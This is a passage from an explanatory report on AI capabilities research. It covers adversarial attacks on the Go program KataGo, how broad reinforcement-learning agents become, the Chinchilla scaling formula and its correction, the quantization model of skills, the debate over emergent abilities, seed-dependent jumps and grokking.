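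| Go program | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
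| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work. A different adversary played the May 2024 version, so the higher win rate in that row does not mean that KataGo became weaker. Apart from the first two rows, each result comes from an adversary trained or retrained against the defence in that row.

The defences increased the compute needed for attacks, and each worked well against attacks the program had already encountered, but they generalised badly to slight variations. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries changed the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it. These changes hardly matter to a human, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which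 KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The adversary using this trick won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 simulations per move, after using 6 per cent as much training compute.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot has little chance to discover it. They haven't proved this, and the weakness could also be common to deep learning systems in general.

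These results suggest that even a narrow system can be hard to verify. KataGo can output only a move and some predictions about the game, so nobody needs to test whether it can write malicious software. But those limits don't guarantee that it will play well in every position. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and ordinary games reach very few of them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang's team know, nobody had exploited these flaws until an opponent was trained specifically to make KataGo lose.

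Searches that need less computation may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does not need to train an opponent before looking for situations where a game-playing system goes wrong. Like the Go adversaries, it can reveal flaws, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

### Is reinforcement learning narrow by nature?

AlphaZero's narrowness could come from reinforcement learning itself or from training on a single game. Keeping the learning method the same and varying the tasks is one way to tell which.

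Cobbe and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of varied training on a small scale with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates every level. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on levels they had never seen. Agents with few training levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, although some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close it. Each agent played only one game, so the variety taught it to handle new levels of that game but not other games. Agents seem to generalise across what varied in their training.

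DeepMind then varied the games themselves. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the goals. The agent's input includes a description of its goal, such as holding a purple ball or staying out of another player's sight. Like AlphaZero, the agents learned through RL, and the final ones had trained on 3.4 million tasks from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They could earn some reward on almost every unseen test task that a human could do, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

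Their successor, AdA, also learned how to learn. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) gave each agent a memory and several attempts at the same task, without telling it all the rules. To score well, the agent had to experiment in the first attempts and use what it found in later ones. On new tasks, AdA improved within a few minutes, about as fast as human players, without any change to its parameters. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than agents trained on 200 million.

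Gato, often discussed alongside these systems, is weaker evidence about RL. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed and colleagues (2022) trained this DeepMind network of 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. Gato learned by predicting the next item in recordings, many of which came from specialist RL agents. It therefore shows that one set of parameters can hold hundreds of skills, but it is little evidence of whether RL could have taught them all. Gato also had trouble with unfamiliar material. When Reed and colleagues held back an Atari boxing game and trained Gato on it afterwards, its earlier training gave it no advantage.

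Work since 2025 supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues had a computer develop the learning rule itself from the experience of many agents, and the rule improved when it drew on a wider range of environments. SIMA 2, which DeepMind presented in November 2025, follows spoken or written instructions in many 3D video games, including some it had not trained on, and completes about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA. But DeepMind built SIMA 2 on Gemini, Google's general model, so it had much of its breadth before it played any game.

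The reverse comparison keeps the task narrow and changes the learning method. Researchers have trained networks to predict the next move in records of a board game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes ways to test such networks, including choosing the legal move most likely to make the network reply with an illegal one. These networks can only continue lists of moves. Like AlexNet, they are narrow even though they are trained without RL, which suggests that breadth depends more on the variety of training tasks than on the learning method.

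The best objection is that the learning rule explains much of why language models became broader than game-playing agents, because it determines which kinds of variety a system can use. RL needs someone to build a situation to act in and a reward for the outcome. XLand contained an enormous number of tasks, but they all involved moving around simple objects in one kind of simulated world, and its agents never learned to do anything else. Next-token prediction can use text about a huge range of subjects without anyone having to build tasks or rewards for them. RL also learns slowly from scratch, since an agent that never stumbles on a reward has nothing to learn from.

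The objection is largely right about what has happened so far. It does not show that RL makes a system narrow, because Procgen agents and AdA both generalised better as researchers added tasks. RL from scratch has lacked a readily available supply of tasks as varied as human writing. Nobody has built one yet, so we don't know how broad an agent trained this way could become.

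## How predicting text turns compute into many abilities

A language model trains on a single task, predicting the next token, but text records many kinds of human activity. The last line of a proof follows from the lines before it, a French sentence in a bilingual document depends on the English one beside it, and the next line of a program depends on what the program is for. Skill at mathematics, translation or programming therefore makes the predictions more accurate, so training strengthens it. With more computation, the average loss falls smoothly and fairly predictably, but it covers so many skills that it gives very little information about which ones a model has learned.

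### Many tasks in one objective

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "2534 + 7261 =". A general method of addition takes up far less room in a network than the memorised sums of all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Similarly, a network needs to know some physics to predict the next word in a conversation between two physicists.

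*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al.), the paper that introduced GPT-2, explains why this can work for any task that people write down. Suppose a document contains the words "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation. Predicting the French means translating the English, and it is part of predicting the document. A model that predicted every part of such documents as well as possible would therefore translate as well as possible.

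That argument applies to a perfect predictor. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and it may lower its loss more by improving on common phrases than by learning to translate. Its training also rewards it for predicting whatever people are likely to write, including their mistakes. Radford and colleagues could only speculate that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks demonstrated in its training text, and they tested this with GPT-2.

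### What GPT-2 picked up

GPT-2 was trained on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved of. Some of these pages happen to include examples of tasks such as translation. In one, a man complains about the word "perfume" and says the French "parfum" is somewhat better.

Radford and colleagues tested the finished model on standard tasks without further training. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:" after the text. This internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" often introduces a summary. Without this hint, the summaries scored 6.4 points lower, so the model had learned what usually follows the abbreviation. Even with the hint, the summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article.

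GPT-2's most surprising ability was translation, because Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed pages in other languages from its training data. A later check found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, about 500 times less than researchers typically used to train translation systems without paired examples. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and beat several of those systems. It was a poor translator, though. The best of those systems scored 33.5, and GPT-2 scored only 5 from English to French.

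GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on questions about a given document, while humans scored 89. It matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. But Radford and colleagues noticed that it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document. Without a document, it answered 4.1 per cent of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest version of the model.

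### Learning a task from the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from the prompt, which they call in-context learning. The network's parameters don't change, so whatever it learns from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt. A "zero-shot" prompt contains an instruction but no examples, a "one-shot" prompt contains one example, and a "few-shot" prompt usually contains 10 to 100.

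On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several. Examples helped less consistently on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. A language model has no indication that the passage must end there, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with solved examples. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2 per cent with no examples to 86.4 per cent with several, but fell to 72.5 per cent with only one. The prompt with several examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

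Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters. On most tasks, the larger models gained more from examples. A fault in the filtering left some test questions in the training text, but Brown and colleagues found this had little effect on most scores.

They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it has met before. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue for a form of recognition. Documents tend to keep to one subject and style, so a model predicts better if it works out early on what kind of document it is reading. The examples in a prompt also have something in common, and the same inference can identify it. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this kind of consistency, and two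 types of network trained on it learned to use examples in a prompt. Larger networks used the examples better than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss.

### A formula for the loss

The loss improves much more regularly than these scores. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found that it falls as a power law in compute. Brown and colleagues extended the range of compute by another factor of 100 and saw only a slight departure from the power law.

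Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

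DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. N^0.34 is about 7,800, so the size term is 406.4/7,800, or 0.052. D^0.28 is about 1,635, so the data term is 0.251. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.99. The data term is almost five times the size term, so a smaller model trained on more data should have reached a lower loss with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 categories of a standard collection, from patents to film subtitles.

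However, the constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph, repeated the fit and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the published formula worse.

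| Constants | Model | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The correction more than halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage, from 0.057 to 0.026. It also lowers the implied best ratio of training tokens to parameters for a given budget from about 70 to about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla and supported by the other two methods in the same paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) then showed that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count was used. This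 ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model with more training, because it costs less to run.

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Small-Scale Experiments* how later research traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how to adjust the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. In their own experiments, a scaling law appeared in models with as few as four million parameters, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. They could estimate it reliably after trying 256 combinations of settings per model size, but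 not after 16.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula fits the data it was based on well, but that its predictions for larger models get worse the more their compute exceeds that of the models in the data.

### The same loss, different skills

The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. A loss of 2.000 means that the model gives the true next token a probability of 13.5 per cent, taking the geometric average over all tokens. At 1.974, the probability is only slightly higher, at 13.9 per cent.

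The difference in the two models' abilities was much easier to see. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher. In conceptual physics, Chinchilla scored 67 per cent to Gopher's 49. But it scored only 32 per cent in college mathematics, where Gopher scored 37, and it also did worse in econometrics, formal logic and one test of moral judgement. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the formula does not predict that physics would gain more than law.

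### Skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain how loss can fall smoothly while particular skills appear. They assume that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that a network either has a quantum or lacks it. They also assume that networks first learn the quanta that are useful most often, and that when quanta are ranked by how often they are used, the frequency falls as a power law. These assumptions lead to a scaling law in four steps.

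1. The quantum at rank k helps to predict a fraction p_k of all tokens, where p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1). The divisor ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks, which makes the fractions add up to 1.
2. Each token depends on one quantum. The loss on that token is b before the network has learned the quantum and a afterwards.
3. A network that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).
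4. Replacing the sum with an integral gives L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1)).

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the gap between the loss and its floor a shrinks as N^−α. This has the same form as the size term in Hoffmann's formula. With α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in the number of quanta divides this gap by about 2.5. Going from 100 quanta to 1,000 requires 900 new ones, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 requires 9,000, so later progress consists of many more skills, each of them rarer.

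Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, so rarer quanta require more text. The exponent for data, β, should then be α/(α+1). Hoffmann's original constants nearly fit this prediction, since 0.34/1.34 is 0.25 and the estimate of β was 0.28. The corrected constants give a predicted β of 0.26, well below the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues found, with a standard error of 0.02. Either the model's account of data is too simple or the quanta differ in how many examples they need.

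### Does learning really come in steps?

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task in which their assumptions hold. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one a neural network must determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd or an even number of ones. Other bits indicate which subtask applies, and the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law. On each subtask, the network made no progress for a while and then improved quickly. It learned the common subtasks first, and the average loss fell smoothly because the separate drops came at different times.

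The results for language models were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models from the Pythia series on about ten million tokens. The loss dropped abruptly at one model size for a few tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. This gradual improvement would fit the theory if those tokens depend on several quanta, but it would also be expected if there were no discrete quanta. Some of the abrupt drops could be noise, because there was only one training run per size.

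They also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the network's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model continued a sequence of numbers. The overall loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the sizes of the groups should have fallen with a slope of −1.083. (The exponent is much lower than Hoffmann's 0.34, probably because this fit has no separate term for the unavoidable loss E.) The measured slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the prediction. But that slope would mean an α of 0.24, nearly three times the observed value, so the result supports the theory only weakly.

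Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete units, or quanta. Their model also treats skills as independent, though they note that skills may build on one another. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. The claim that networks learn frequent skills before rare ones seems the safest part of the model. Researchers separately dispute whether individual abilities arrive suddenly.

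### A skill too rare to see in the loss

The average loss barely changes when a model learns a rare skill, whether it learns the skill suddenly or gradually. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, the unit of loss when surprise is measured with natural logarithms. The model now gives the right token about 7.4 times as much probability, for example 74 per cent instead of 10. The loss averaged over all tokens falls by only 0.000002 nats.

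Under the corrected formula, adding about five million parameters to Chinchilla's 70 billion would lower the loss by as much as gaining the skill does. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is about 13,000 times that amount, and the standard error of E, the formula's constant term, is alone 0.03. Nobody could therefore tell from the loss curve that the model had gained the skill.

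The model would still have plenty of chances to learn the skill, because about 300,000 tokens would depend on it in training text the size of GPT-3's. A developer would see a large improvement by measuring the loss on those tokens alone, but would first have to think of the skill and collect the right texts. The average loss also looks the same whether the skill is naming rare mosses or spotting a certain kind of security flaw.

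The loss is still some guide to ability. Lourie and colleagues cite research in which models trained on the same data with the same loss had the same abilities, even when their sizes and designs differed. Xie's artificial dataset is a small exception. So the loss can indicate that two models are about equally capable, but not what they can do. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help predict the training text, but that also requires somebody to name the skill in advance.

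### The same idea tested on AlphaZero

Neumann and Gros tested the quantization model on AlphaZero players in 2024, using board positions in place of quanta. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of positions also followed a power law, because the games branch with each move. Every game of Connect Four starts with the empty board. If players moved at random, each of the seven positions after the first move would appear in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 sequences after the second in one forty-ninth. Frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to rank, though it drops in steps from one move to the next, which real rules and skilled play smooth out.

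The players predicted results best in the most frequent positions, as the model implies. Frequent positions come early in the game, and a conventional solver needs much more time for them than for late ones, so easiness does not explain the players' accuracy. When Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the players chose their moves, the frequencies of positions changed, and the benefit of larger networks changed with them.

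Other results fit the model less well, so positions are only a rough substitute for quanta. The loss rose smoothly from common positions to rare ones, with no sharp boundary between what a network had learned and what it hadn't. Neumann and Gros suggest that positions are not independent, so a network that learns one also learns something about similar ones. The frequencies of positions also fell with an exponent of about 0.8 to 1.0. This exponent is α + 1 in Michaud's notation, and his formula requires it to be greater than 1.

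Checkers and Oware (a game of sowing and capturing seeds), in which larger networks eventually played worse, departed further from the theory. In both games, captures empty the board, so many different matches end in the same few positions, and these late positions become unusually frequent. The larger Oware networks predicted late positions better than smaller networks did, but early positions worse. The opening matters more, and search can handle most endings without much help. The largest network learned the early positions and then partly forgot them. Neumann and Gros think this may happen because the outcome of a late position is nearly fixed, while the value of an early one keeps changing as the players improve. They have not confirmed this, and removing all late positions from training did not solve the problem. The quantization model does not allow for this kind of forgetting, because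 in it a larger network keeps every common skill and adds rarer ones.

Both kinds of system therefore train on a few very common items and many rare ones, and with more computation a network generally learns rarer ones. The rare items for a Connect Four network are more Connect Four positions, while those for a language model involve different skills, because the people who wrote the text were doing different things. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) also traces the models' abilities to the structured knowledge in their training data. GPT-2 learned some French from scraps of text that its developers had meant to exclude, and they found out by giving it a translation test.

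## Do new abilities appear suddenly with scale?

Average loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on some individual tasks have stayed near zero through several model sizes and then risen sharply. In 2022, researchers began to call such abilities emergent. Critics replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers, and they were largely right about arithmetic, the best-known example. However, later experiments have found skills that networks do learn abruptly, at a point that depends on luck as well as size.

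### The jumps of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They searched published results for tasks on which models did no better than chance up to some size and much better beyond it. For each task, they recorded the first model to rise above chance:

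| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
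| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These figures are approximate. Google trained PaLM in three sizes, and the largest took about eight times as much compute as the middle one, so PaLM's skill at Word in Context could have appeared anywhere between the two, gradually or suddenly. The figures also vary between model families. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 first scored above zero at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while LaMDA, another Google model, needed 10²³. Wei and colleagues therefore did not treat the threshold as a fixed property of the ability, and expected better training data to lower it.

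The Word in Context test is an example of how such a result could mislead experts. When GPT-3 failed the test, Brown and colleagues suspected its design and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed with the same basic design as GPT-3 but more compute.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had described the same pattern a few months earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to one day's weather, which can change sharply while the average hardly moves.

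### How scoring can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues noted that strict scoring might partly explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Most arithmetic tests use exact match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right. On six tasks with apparent jumps, the models' loss on the correct answers was already falling at sizes where their scores were still close to chance.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a mathematical argument. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. The probability of getting one token right is then

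p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so p rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If the answer has L tokens and mistakes on them are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
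| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five mistakes in an average answer, but raises the exact-match score only from almost zero to 11 per cent. Removing the last two mistakes produces nearly all of the visible rise. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will probably score zero on a hundred questions. A shortage of large models also exaggerates it, because a curve with few points at the largest sizes can look like a sudden jump.

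Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because a model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a question has two options and the probability of the right one rises from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52 in successively larger models. The score on that question is 0, 0, 0 and then 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls steadily from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.23. This scoring rule explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. If the questions differ in difficulty, the probability of the right answer will pass 0.5 at different model sizes, and the average score will rise gradually.

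### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, scores improved steadily instead. A larger test showed that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. Four model sizes are too few to show a smooth curve in detail, but the arithmetic results all fit the scoring explanation.

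They next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed signs of emergence, and exact match and multiple choice accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had marked by hand. The strength of this evidence depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules, since a commonly used rule will account for many jumps whatever their cause. LaMDA, whose outputs were public, provided more direct evidence. On multiple-choice tasks where its accuracy had jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly with scale.

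The third test was to create jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving a point only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

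These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, and that one did so for GPT-3's arithmetic. They do not show that every jump arose this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, some combinations will show apparent jumps through noise alone.

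### Does a smoother score settle the matter?

Wei's reply on his website, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for giving partial credit would be arbitrary. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model's improvement to that of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of her jump increases steadily with training, while her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost none to almost certain over a short period. Both measurements are correct, but the second is the relevant one for judging whether she can clear the hurdle.

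A score that improves smoothly may look predictable afterwards without having helped anyone predict a jump in advance, which would make it more useful. Schaeffer and colleagues chose arithmetic because its jump was already famous, then found a score on which the jump disappeared. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, objects that their paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when. Wei had seen the loss on correct answers fall in small models, but could not use it to predict the size at which the exact-match score would rise.

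Some jumps also remain when researchers use a different score. Wei gives the example of converting words from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. On this task, the loss curve bends sharply at a certain model size, and several scores that give partial credit rise at the same point.

### Thresholds in the loss

The most systematic evidence of this kind comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. When they plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

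On eight of the 12 sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, models performed at chance level until the loss fell below about 2.2, when scores began to climb. This threshold applies only to this text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so it cannot be compared with the losses of Gopher or Chinchilla.

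Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring method had produced the threshold by measuring the probability of the right answer and the Brier score on the exam questions. Both showed the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25: (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that gives 70 per cent to one wrong option and 10 per cent to each of the others scores 1.32, so it can improve a lot by becoming less sure of itself, without knowing any more answers. A smooth Brier curve can therefore suggest growing skill where there is none, unless it is compared with the score for guessing.

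They propose to define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This explains why a threshold in the loss looks like a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are constants. Setting this equal to a threshold η and solving for N gives

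N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

and every model smaller than this stays at chance. More training text would lower the loss and move the threshold to a smaller model, which fits the finding that LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on MMLU.

Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually as loss fell past the threshold. This is stronger evidence that some abilities are absent for a long time than that they arrive all at once. Du and colleagues suspect that scores on four of the test sets improved late because those sets are harder. A model might also fail exam questions because it hasn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, but one of the reading tests had a similar format and scores on it improved from the start.

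### One run can jump while the average climbs

Most graphs of scores against size show one model per size, because training a large model even once is expensive. Yet two training runs with the same design and data can end differently, since training begins from random parameters and presents the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same models with many seeds and found that the results often fell into two groups, with few in between (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025, updated February 2026).

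Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and another had not. As the models grew, the share that succeeded and the average score rose steadily, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

Invented figures make the effect easy to see. Suppose that a successful model scores 90 per cent and an unsuccessful one 5 per cent:

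| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump somewhere in this table, but where it appears depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sudden or a nearly straight curve for the same task by choosing different random seeds.

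The results still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes continuously, so the scoring method did not cause the split. They did find one real threshold in size. Single-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single series of models would give a misleading idea of how large a network has to be.

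To test larger models without training them from scratch, the researchers took two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and repeated this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the models with 500 million parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero and could not produce answers in the right format, while the other scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored about 25 per cent or higher. Increasing the share of MMLU questions helped the smaller model in the same way as increasing its size. Much of this jump comes from learning the test's format, and a damaged model that relearns a skill may behave differently from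 one that learns it for the first time.

A third experiment shows that the groups can reflect different rules. Small models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a cruder rule based on word order. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on new sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but a few scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

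### Grokking: memorising first, understanding later

These comparisons don't show what happens inside a network when it gains a skill. One well-studied case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this in a small transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 follows 4.

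The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. Within 1,000 training steps, it answered nearly all of these correctly. On the other half, it showed almost no improvement until about 100,000 steps, and it didn't answer nearly all of them correctly until near a million. Anyone who had stopped training after 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

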